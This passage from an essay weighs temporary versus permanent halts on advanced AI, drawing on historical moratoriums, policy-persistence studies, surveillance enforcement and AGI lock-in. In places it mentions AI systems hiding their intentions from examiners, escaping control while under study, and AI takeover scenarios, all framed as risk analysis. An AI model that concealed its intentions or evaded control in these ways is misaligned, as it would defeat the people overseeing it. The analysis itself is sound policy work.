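Gan then supposes that there are 13 possible versions of safety research and that the regulator does not know which is real. The versions differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger systems, and whether it also speeds up capability research. A policy's *regret* is how much it raises the probability of catastrophe compared with the policy a regulator would choose if they knew which version was real. The uninformed regulator picks the constant shares that minimize the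 largest regret across the 13 versions.

In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capabilities, the regret is at most 0.28 percentage points. In the others, it reaches 5.90 points in Gan's main case, where computing power no longer needed for capability research goes to customers as soon as development ends. Safety work that also advances capabilities causes less delay and smaller losses for customers, so an informed regulator could justify more of it.

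In this exercise, knowing whether safety work advances capabilities would eliminate the 5.90 points of regret. Knowing whether safety work is productive would eliminate none of that regret and barely change the decision, so a halt that only improved the estimate of productivity would have little option value for this regulator.

The exercise covers only constant shares. Also, a policy with small regret can still carry a large risk. If the danger continues after the final system arrives, the regulator's chosen policy leaves a probability of catastrophe above 99%, and its regret is small because none of the other available policies does much better.

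### The safety windfall

Bostrom expects a much sharper change in the productivity of safety research than the threefold rise in the table. Before AGI exists, researchers can work only on theory and on weaker systems, and they do not know which designs will matter. Once a system is ready, they can examine it directly, run it under restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He divides the time after a system becomes available into four phases:

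| Phase | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| 2b | About a year | Fast |
| 2c | Several years | About as slow as before AGI |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow |

Safety progress slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first. A short halt at the start of phase 2a therefore adds more safety than a halt of the same length years earlier, and extending it into phase 2d adds very little. In Bostrom's calculations, which also count the deaths that occur during a delay, the best pause at this stage usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, it is best to speed up the work before AGI to reach the productive phases sooner. His general advice is to move quickly toward AGI and slowly once it is reached.

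In one version of the model, the halt also yields information about how dangerous the system is. At the start, the system's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. Developers test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. With these tests available, the best plan is a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date.

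The windfall is assumed, though there are reasons to expect one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with models from a few years earlier. No one knows how large the effect will be or how quickly it will fade.

Bostrom also assumes that the system can cause a catastrophe only when its developers launch it, so studying it beforehand adds no danger of that kind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead treats every system as dangerous while it runs. After the 18 months at full speed, pausing for a single month would carry a risk of more than 40%, even with extra safety research. The case for halting late rather than early therefore depends heavily on whether developers can study a finished system without losing control of it.

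### Can a late halt still happen?

Critics worry that people will follow only the first half of Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbour". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader who replied to Bostrom on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the phrase in support of acceleration, even though the paper says it does not prescribe any policy.

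Even people who intend to stop late may be unable to. The simplest kind of late halt is for the leading developer to pause until a competitor catches up. Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But he observes that any current lead is a few months at most. That might cover phase 2a but little of phase 2b, so competitors or their governments would have to agree to a longer halt.

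There might be little time to agree on a pause. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, AI passes through the upper half of its range of abilities in the last three of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months. A late pause also cannot undo risks that people have already run. In the case most favorable to delay, research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge loses its value. If the ceiling for all companies together is also about three times as high as in the main scenario, a 12-month pause satisfies both promises only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. With an earlier start, too much of what researchers learn is out of date by the end, and with a later one, the risk has already exceeded the ceiling.

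A late halt therefore has to be much more effective than an early one to make up for the chance that it never happens. Suppose the transition risk is 20%, and an early halt would lower it to 15% and a late halt to 10%. If the early halt is certain, relying on the late one is better only if the late one is more than 50% likely to happen.

The novelist Samuel Butler raised this worry in 1872, in a passage that Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, when he wrote that the progress of machines should be "checked while we can still check it". But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would be useful. Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes avoids some of this difficulty, because governments can develop inspection methods and negotiate agreements while the technology is still advancing. If they wait until a dangerous system is ready,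 that work will take up time they need to study the system.

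## Do temporary halts end, and what makes them last?

Waiting is worthwhile only if q, the chance that the halt becomes permanent, is low enough. Nobody can measure q before a halt happens, so most arguments about it start from earlier halts.

### Eight earlier halts

Barnett's 2023 essay sorts past moratoriums into two classes. Some ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which splices together DNA from different organisms, and the 2014 halt in US funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Others turned into indefinite bans. Here Barnett lists the halts on nuclear tests above ground, on human cloning, and on edits to human embryos that later generations would inherit. The table compares some of these cases with others that fit the two classes less neatly. (Bt brinjal is an eggplant with a bacterial gene that protects it from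 insects.)

| Halt | Stated length | Condition for ending it | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests by the US, the Soviet Union and Britain, 1958 | One year, renewable | Progress toward a treaty with inspections | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests | Treaty in force |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | Indefinite | None | The ban stood for more than 50 years | A presidential order of June 2025 called for its repeal |
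| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | None fixed | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists agreed to resume in February 1975 | Over |
| Commercial whaling, voted in 1982 | Review by 1990 | Assessment of whale stocks, then a vote | Members never agreed on new quotas | In force, with Norway and Japan hunting outside it |
| Bt brinjal in India, 2010 | None fixed | Studies that satisfy both scientists and the public | Bangladesh approved the crop in 2013, but India did not | In force |
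| German nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | Safety review | Parliament voted that summer to close every reactor | All closed since April 2023 |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | None fixed | New rules for reviewing proposals | The government lifted it in December 2017 | Over, but a new order suspended funding for dangerous work in May 2025 |
| US review of trials of heritable genome editing, 2015 | One year at a time | Lapses unless Congress renews it | Congress has renewed it repeatedly | No trial has gone ahead |

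The nuclear tests fit Barnett's classes less well than the essay suggests. The halt of 1958 broke down before the treaty of 1963. In September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded. Countries carried out 178 tests in 1962, still the record for a year. Under the treaty, members gave up the testing method that spread fallout around the world, but they kept their weapons programs and were allowed to test underground, which they did for decades.

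The recombinant DNA moratorium is the usual example of a halt that worked. In July 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put animal virus genes into bacteria. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They had learned little about the danger in those seven months, but they now had a plan for handling it. Most of the reassuring evidence came later, from the experiments themselves, and the US National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. This gradual approach resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, with a short pause at the start.

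The biologists who stopped the work wanted to do that work themselves, and they could restart it without a vote by any legislature. Politicians did impose a local halt in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council, alarmed by plans for a new laboratory at Harvard, declared a three-month moratorium in July 1976. The council extended it, then lifted it the next February after a panel of residents studied the question and recommended allowing the research with extra precautions.

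The moratorium on commercial whaling, an old industry rather than a new technology, came with an unusually explicit promise of review. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets quotas, voted to cut all commercial quotas to zero from the 1985–86 season. The same rule committed the commission to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider new quotas. By the early 1990s its scientists had developed a procedure for calculating safe catches and unanimously recommended it. The commission postponed adopting it, and in 1993 the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the commission accepted the procedure in principle, but members would not use it until they agreed on an inspection system. Talks on that system broke down in 2006.

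Opponents of whaling had good reason to insist on inspection, because Soviet fleets had secretly killed far more whales than they reported. But many governments had come to oppose commercial whaling no matter how large the whale stocks were. New quotas require three-quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission, so just over a quarter of the members can keep the moratorium in place indefinitely. In 2018 Japan lost an attempt to restore commercial quotas by 41 votes to 27. It left the commission the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

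Germany's moratorium began in March 2011, days after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Angela Merkel's government shut down the oldest reactors for three months and ordered a safety review of all 17. In May the government's commission on reactor safety reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. Parliament still voted at the end of June to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022.

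Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium probably did not cause its phase-out of nuclear power, though Barnett cites it as a temporary halt that became permanent. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the Fukushima accident. The moratorium suspended that extension, and Germany then returned to roughly the 2002 plan.

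Later events are better evidence of entrenchment. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government kept the last three reactors running for only three and a half extra months. They closed in April 2023, although a poll that month found that most Germans thought the closure was wrong. By then the operators had spent years preparing to close, and they are now dismantling the plants. Japan went without any nuclear power for almost two years after the Fukushima accident, but its utilities kept many plants in working order and had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024.

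### What the record can and cannot show

Eight cases are too few to estimate q, and they are not a fair sample. People remember the halts that led to long fights and forget many of those that ended without trouble. In January 2012, researchers studying bird flu transmission announced a 60-day pause. It lasted a year, and few people outside the field still mention it. A halt still in force may also end later; the American ban on supersonic flight looked permanent for half a century.

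None of these halts stopped a whole field everywhere. The recombinant DNA moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment, the gain-of-function halt covered one government's funding for work on three groups of viruses, and India's moratorium covers one crop in one country. The halt on heritable genome editing comes closest to being worldwide, because many countries forbid the practice, but scientists still edit embryos in the laboratory without starting pregnancies.

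A worldwide halt on advanced AI would therefore differ from all of them, with uncertain effects on q. Bangladeshi farmers could show what Bt brinjal does in ordinary fields, but a worldwide halt would leave no foreign users to learn from and no foreign competitors, whose success often persuades a government to lift a ban. But advanced AI would be worth far more economically than whale meat or a pest-resistant eggplant, so governments would have a much stronger reason to resume.

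### How long do ordinary laws last?

Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) describes a study that avoids some of these selection problems. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that American voters decided in close referendums since 1900, then checked whether each was in force decades later.

The study compares policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, a method called *regression discontinuity design*. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote was probably about as popular as one that won 49.5%, so if the two groups still differ decades later, the result of the vote is probably the reason.

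Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum makes the policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. The 100-year figure can come only from referendums held before the mid-1920s. Laws passed by Congress and state legislatures show similar persistence, as do referendums in other countries.

The 40-point difference between the two groups also implies a minimum survival rate. If passing adds more than 40 points, more than 40% of the policies that barely passed must still be in force. For that to hold after a century, voters and legislators must have removed them at an average rate of less than about 1% a year.

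A halt that a legislature narrowly adopts therefore has a substantial chance of still being in place 20 years later. But the study compares passing with failing, so the decision not to halt is persistent too. A society that narrowly rejects a halt is less likely to have one decades later than a society that narrowly adopts it. This supports Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes early, and it means that neither choice is as easy to revise as its supporters may assume.

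Several features of a halt on AI might make it less persistent than the average policy. Freitas-Groff found less persistence among referendums that directly affected more people or received more news coverage before the campaign. Suggestive evidence also links less persistence to policies that are easy to negotiate over. In Congress, for example, failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form. A halt that governments can tighten or loosen by degrees may therefore be easier to change than one that is either on or off.

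Most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them, while a halt with an end date needs a new decision to continue. An end date does not always make much difference. The American rule on heritable genome editing bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. It is part of an annual spending law, so Congress must renew it each year. In 2019 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives left it out of a draft, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

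A halt could also last a century without being permanent. If legislators removed policies at a steady 1% a year, half would be gone within about 70 years and 99% within about 460. A century-long halt would deny superintelligence to everyone now alive, which matters greatly on a person-affecting view. But a halt would be permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense only if something kept it in place for far longer than ordinary laws last.

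### How a halt outlasts its purpose

Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary moratorium on AI by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. The main fear is that a system will hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Barnett doubts that developers could prove a system safe in six months, or perhaps even in decades, without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems.

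Other technologies face the same difficulty. After n trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a product harms fewer than one user in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 unharmed users, and a complete halt allows none. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, set a condition of this kind in 2010 by requiring independent studies to establish the long-term safety of Bt brinjal to the satisfaction of both professionals and the public. The regulator's own committee had already recommended approving the crop. By 2018 about 27,000 farmers in Bangladesh were growing it, and India's moratorium was still in place.

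In the worked example, a demand for proof of safety can become a test that rejects every technology, good or bad, and waiting for that test is worth zero, the same as never introducing the technology. But regulators approve drugs and aircraft without such proof, and they could treat AI the same way. The 2014 halt on gain-of-function funding ended when officials published a framework for reviewing risky proposals. The government could meet this condition by its own efforts because nobody had to show that the research was safe. A halt with this kind of condition is easier to lift, but it has less option value because it can end even if society has learned little.

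A second obstacle is the overhang that builds up if chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt. Barnett cites estimates that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends continued through a five-year halt, the same training budget would buy 300 to 600 times as much effective computing power at the end as at the start. After ten years, it would buy more than 100,000 times as much.

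Those figures are probably too high, because companies that could not train large systems would buy fewer chips and do less research on algorithms. But if the overhang grows at all, each year of delay makes lifting the halt look more dangerous. Officials who foresee a jump in capabilities may extend the halt to avoid it, which makes the eventual jump larger. The burst of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 shows how quickly activity can rebound after a halt, although political tension also contributed to the burst.

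Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising a cap in small steps, and Barnett allows that they might lift a pause "only very slowly". An overhang also makes breaking the halt more rewarding, because the first to do so can use all the accumulated inputs. Fear of an overhang may therefore lead governments acting together to extend a halt, while the potential gain tempts each of them to leave it.

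A ban can also last because it gains supporters with other motives. Barnett expects this to happen with an AI pause, which might attract workers who fear for their jobs. These people know what they could lose if the pause ends, whereas patients who would benefit from a drug that nobody has invented yet cannot organize because they don't know they would benefit. Supporters may also find new reasons for a ban when the old ones weaken. The main official reason for the whaling moratorium was that stocks were depleted, but people who believe killing whales is wrong have reason to support it even if stocks recover.

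Bostrom thinks a government moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that follows a mass political campaign against AI, because the campaign may stigmatize the idea of superintelligence. But a moratorium may not be adopted without such a campaign.

### "Not today"

Even people who sincerely want the technology may keep postponing it. In a footnote, Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. The hesitation is an example of *hyperbolic discounting*, which means giving far more weight to immediate costs and benefits than to slightly later ones. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain it. A government might likewise agree to launch superintelligence in five years, decide "not today" when the date arrives, and make the same decision at every new date.

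A temporary pause can last for generations even if nobody changes their mind. Young people have reason to wait longer than old people, because they are likely to live to see a later and safer launch. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may choose to wait, and then, as it grows old, hand the decision to another generation with its own reasons for delay.

Suppose the transition risk is 40% and halves every 20 years. Decision-makers have a 6% chance of dying in the next 20 years and, if they survive, a 15% chance of dying in the 20 after that. They want to maximize their own chance of living to see a successful launch.

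| Plan of the first generation | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 60% |
| Launch in 20 years | 75% |
| Launch in 40 years | 72% |

The first generation therefore plans a 20-year halt. After 20 years, the risk is 20% and a new generation is in charge. Launching immediately would give its members an 80% chance, but waiting another 20 years would give them 85%, so they extend the halt. After 40 years, the risk is 10%. Launching then would give the third generation a 90% chance and waiting would give it 89%, so it ends the halt. The change of generations doubles the length of the halt but does not make it permanent.

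The result is different if safety research stalls while people continue to expect progress. Suppose the risk remains at 20%, but experts always predict that it will fall to 10% in the next 20 years. Each generation then faces the same choice as the second one did, and each extends the halt. In this example, the halt never ends because each generation is too optimistic about what waiting will achieve, not because it is too cautious.

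Bostrom expects competition to prevent indefinite delay in most cases, because someone will tire of waiting and go ahead. Indefinite delay is a greater risk if one dominant actor controls the technology, or if an international body has wide discretion over timing. Bostrom also thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the kind of halt most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere else. Such a ban is also the best protection against a rival who destroys the option to wait, so protecting that option can make the halt harder to end.

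### Money and skill

A government can lift a halt and find that nobody is ready to resume. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay published on LessWrong in late November, argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of low investment and slow progress. According to the essay, AI advances because computing becomes cheaper and investors spend more on it. Spending drives progress in the short run, but it depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, progress would depend on cheaper computing alone.

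American nuclear policy offers a partial precedent. President Jimmy Carter halted the commercial reprocessing of used reactor fuel in 1977, and President Ronald Reagan lifted the halt in 1981. A large plant in South Carolina, by then mostly complete, never opened. Cheap uranium had made reprocessing a poor investment, and companies also faced the risk that a later president would change the policy again.

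A ban can also discourage the work that would make it unnecessary. A 1973 US rule prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, regardless of how much noise they made. Even a quiet supersonic airliner could not have flown at full speed between New York and Los Angeles, so manufacturers had less reason to design one.

During a halt, a field can lose skills as well as funding. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, yet Britain needed more than five years to build its own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone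 who wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the craft.

Something like this happened on a small scale in the 2000s, when American engineers set out to refurbish a submarine warhead and found that they no longer knew how to make one of its materials, code-named Fogbank. Few records survived, and almost everyone who had made it in the 1980s had left or retired. The engineers relearned the process, but the program was delayed by at least a year.

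The loss of skill therefore better explains why restarts are delayed than why halts become permanent. AI developers would also keep more of their knowledge than weapons designers, because they could store and exactly copy code, research papers and trained systems. But they would lose the experience of running very large projects, which their successors would have to acquire again.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer for investment. Suppose a pause caused spending on AI to fall tenfold. If the price of computing continued to halve every two to three years, the smaller budget would buy as much computing power as before after about seven to ten years. After a hundredfold fall, this would take 13 to 20 years. It could take longer, because AI companies are major customers for advanced chips and losing their business would slow progress in hardware. Even so, the fall in spending would delay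 AI by between one and several decades, unless something else also kept the technology from returning.

### How likely is a lasting halt on AI?

In the best-known estimate, from 2023, Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that have no fixed and predictable end date and delay its spread by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. The restrictions need not last forever to count.

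This is often described as the chance of an indefinite pause, but it differs from q. It includes the chance that governments act at all, whereas q is conditional on a halt. It also counts a halt that ends after 11 years, if nobody knew the end date in advance, and rules strict enough to work like a ban. Barnett compares such rules to American nuclear regulation, under which companies may legally build reactors but have added almost no capacity since 1990.

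Someone who accepted a 30% chance of such restrictions, but thought that one in 20 of them would last forever, would put the chance of a permanent ban at only 1.5%. Barnett's estimate does not include the share of restrictions that would last forever.

Katja Grace (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Live disagreements with people around me* that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. If the technology is as good as its supporters believe, she argues, people will not forget about it. She also objects that those who worry about a permanent halt seem to trust their own generation's decisions much more than those of later generations, and to make huge sacrifices to keep the choice for themselves. She adds that the opposing view seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

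The argument leaves out that a halt can last even when everyone remembers what it prevents. Japan wanted to resume commercial whaling throughout the three decades it spent under the moratorium, and most Germans wanted to keep their last reactors when the operators closed them. Wanting the technology is not enough if a minority can block the vote, or if the people and equipment needed to use it are gone. Later generations may also be less free to choose than Grace assumes, because they inherit the institutions and interests that grew up around the halt.

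Still, the record supports Grace's view more than the claim that a pause now would probably be permanent. wolajacy holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that the present may be humanity's best chance. The essay's argument about investment is a good reason to expect a slow restart, but not to expect investors to stay away for centuries from a technology that could make them enormously rich. AI has been through two long winters, in the 1970s and around 1990, and investment returned both times.

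In most of the longer halts, those who wanted the technology enough also found a way around the ban. Japan left the whaling commission, Bangladesh planted the eggplant that India would not, and France and China, which had not signed the 1963 test ban treaty, went on to test bombs in the atmosphere. Barnett expects the same pressure on an AI halt, and doubts that governments could maintain one for more than a few decades without something close to a global police state. If that is right, a high q requires a regime that can block every way around the ban and stay in power indefinitely. A halt that leaves some ways around it is unlikely to last forever, but it also protects less against the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

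## Is lasting stagnation as irreversible as extinction?

Many supporters of caution conclude that stagnation is never final in the way extinction is, because even a very long halt leaves people alive who could lift it. Whether they are right depends partly on what "irreversible" means.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Environmental lawyers have the same problem with the word "irreversible". In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. If a company starts drilling for oil in Alaska five years late, nobody can go back and use that oil during those five years.

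Environmentalists usually use "irreversible" to mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Sunstein treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. People can replant a forest, though sometimes at prohibitive cost, but nobody can revive the people whom air pollution kills. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but a trivial harm, such as losing a wisdom tooth, remains trivial even if it is permanent.

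Sunstein also describes the idea from environmental ethics that some losses differ in kind from anything people might receive in exchange. For example, no sum of money replaces an extinct species. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) adds that people can sometimes repair part of a loss, but not enough of it. If legislators lifted a ban on a medical technology after a thousand years, later patients would benefit, but the people who had died waiting would not.

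In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein used option value to argue for extra precautions against irreversible harms. But in his 2008 paper he warned, as Pindyck does, that every option may cause irreversible losses, for instance when a country burns less coal and builds more nuclear plants.

Extinction and stagnation are easier to compare if we distinguish losses that are physically impossible to undo, losses that people could undo only with great difficulty, and losses that people could undo but never choose to. The third kind is rare with forests and species but common with bans, which a single vote can often end.

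| Outcome | Obstacle to reversing it | Sense in which it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nobody is left to act | Physically impossible to undo |
| An AI system takes control but some people survive | They would have to defeat a more capable opponent | Close to impossible |
| Engineers lose their know-how, as with Fogbank | Their successors have to relearn it | Possible but costly |
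| A world ban that most people support | They do not want to lift it | Possible but never chosen |
| A world ban that a police state enforces | The rulers refuse and nobody else can act | Possible for the rulers, close to impossible for everyone else |

### Why survivors have an advantage

The argument for treating extinction as worse is that it leaves nobody to reverse it, while people in a stagnant world can still change their minds. New evidence may persuade them, a later generation may want something different, or the governments that enforce the ban may fall out with each other. Any one of these could end the halt, and people who fail in one century can try again in the next. If the two losses are otherwise equally large, it is better to risk the one that people may still reverse.

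How much better lasting stagnation is than extinction depends on how long the survivors have to end it. Suppose a halt has a constant yearly chance c of ending, and the yearly background risk of existential catastrophe is h. The chance that a catastrophe strikes before the halt ends is then about h/(c + h).

| Average length of the halt if nothing else intervenes | Catastrophe comes first, if background risk is 1 in 1,000 a year | Catastrophe comes first, if background risk is 1 in 100,000 a year |
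|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 1% |
| 100,000 years | 99% | 50% |

A halt can therefore become permanent even if it would eventually have ended, because humanity can die out before people change their minds. But if the halt would last only a few centuries and the world is otherwise fairly safe, people will very probably survive to get another chance. The argument for asymmetry is strong in that case, but weak if c is extremely small.

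### Enforcement that outlasts its purpose

Critics of long halts argue that enforcing a halt could make it hard to end. To keep a technology suppressed everywhere, governments may need surveillance and centralized power, and those who hold that power can use it against anyone who wants to end the halt.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known description of what such enforcement might involve. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Once people have drawn a ball, they cannot put it back. In his main example, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might then close physics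 departments and confiscate glass, but some cities would probably still be destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
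- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when their vital security interests are involved.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He finds a general halt to technology unpromising, because it would require people everywhere to all but stop inventing, and success would itself be permanent stagnation. He prefers narrow bans. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. Changing people's motives would also help little if one determined person were enough to cause the disaster. He concludes that general protection would require much stronger global governance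 and policing that stops people before they act.

To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official watches the video and can send the police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world economic output.

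Bostrom's system is meant to let technology continue safely, so it has to guard against every possible black ball. A ban on a single technology needs less, but Barnett argues that a long ban on AI would eventually need something similar. Most governments would like to close tax havens but have failed, because a country gains so much by becoming one. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting ban would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

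Enforcement would also become harder over time. Suppose training a dangerous system costs $1 billion when the ban begins, so inspectors need to watch only a few large organizations. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, cheaper computing alone would reduce the cost to $1 million in 20 to 30 years. If algorithms also kept improving, the same drop would take about six years. At that price, thousands of organizations could afford to break the ban. Governments could slow the decline by restricting chip production and research on algorithms. But much of that research consists of small experiments and published ideas, so governments would have to police what people write.

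Supporters of AI chip controls sometimes compare them to uranium controls. Critics reply that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity. But AI chips run programs of every kind, so controls strict enough to catch every dangerous program would expose a great deal of legitimate activity and give whoever ran them power over a resource the whole economy needs.

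Such a regime could survive after the technology had become safe, or after people had stopped believing it was dangerous. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that a system of home cameras might operate lawfully for years and still be hard to dismantle before the wrong people took control of it. Bostrom says that building such a system and holding it in reserve creates "turnkey totalitarianism". A world government would add a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Barnett adds that the regime's effects on culture could outlast it. Decades after reunification, voters in eastern Germany are still more likely than western voters to support socialist politicians.

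Accepting a regime that formed to prevent devastation could be a bad exchange even if the danger is real. Bostrom defines "devastation" as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half its economic output for more than a decade. Civilization could recover from many such disasters, but it might not be able to recover from the regime.

Bostrom answers that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to approve each use and nobody saw more than they needed to. He adds that a project begun by well-meaning people in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis. But he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and he says very little about them in his paper.

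### Could a police state keep a ban forever?

Surveillance did not make earlier police states permanent. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million people, yet the regime collapsed within months. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that such regimes have usually weakened after a committed leader died and a less committed one took over, and that comparison with richer and freer countries also undermined them.

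A world government would not face that comparison, or any pressure from abroad. Japan's rulers severely restricted foreign trade and travel for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that they open the country. Under a worldwide ban, no outside power could do this. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years.

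Even a world government would depend on people who age, disagree and disobey. Advanced AI might remove that dependence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that such AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that this was among the weakest parts of his case, because it rested on little more than informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

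Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman made the argument in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They ask what has brought institutions down in the past and how AGI could remove each cause:

1. Founders die, and their successors want different things. An institution could store a detailed account of its aims in digital form, with enough backup copies to correct errors, together with AI systems that interpret the account as the founders would have done.
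2. Officials drift from their orders or rebel. AI systems could do the officials' work, and the institution could regularly compare them with stored originals and replace any that had changed.
3. Enemies or natural disasters destroy the institution. If most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and defend it, no human rival could overthrow it, and it could spread its copies widely enough to survive most disasters.

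Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this is feasible, leaving open how likely anyone is to do it. They also assume that engineers can make AI systems reliably follow instructions, which nobody yet knows how to do.

There is reason to doubt that a ban on AGI could be permanent, because its enforcers would lack AGI, the tool that would make their rule permanent. Regimes without AGI have rarely lasted more than a few centuries, which suggests that c, the chance that the stagnation ends, is at least a few tenths of a percent a year. Removing foreign rivals might reduce c considerably, but probably not to one in 100,000.

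The distinction is not completely sharp. Bostrom's Panopticon needs only software that recognizes suspicious behavior, and a ban that stopped AI just short of human ability would leave enforcers with tools that automate much of the work of a secret police force. Those tools could protect a ruler from rebellion for a lifetime, but they would not ensure that the next ruler shared the same goals.

A regime that bans advanced AI for everyone else but keeps it for itself is an exception, because it would have the power to suppress rivals and the technology to preserve that power indefinitely. This could be an existential catastrophe if the rulers permanently denied everyone else most of what the future could offer, though it would not strictly be technological stagnation, since the rulers could still develop new technology.

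Such a regime might grow out of a sincere attempt to halt AI development. Enforcers could argue that they needed advanced AI to find secret projects, or to defend the world if one succeeded. Outsiders would have trouble checking how they used it. Supporters of a halt therefore have reason to insist that it bind the enforcers too, even if this makes enforcement less effective.

Lock-in is also a danger without a halt, because a company or government that reached AGI first might use it to secure power permanently. A ban that covers everyone at least postpones the technology that makes extreme lock-in possible.

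### The long reflection

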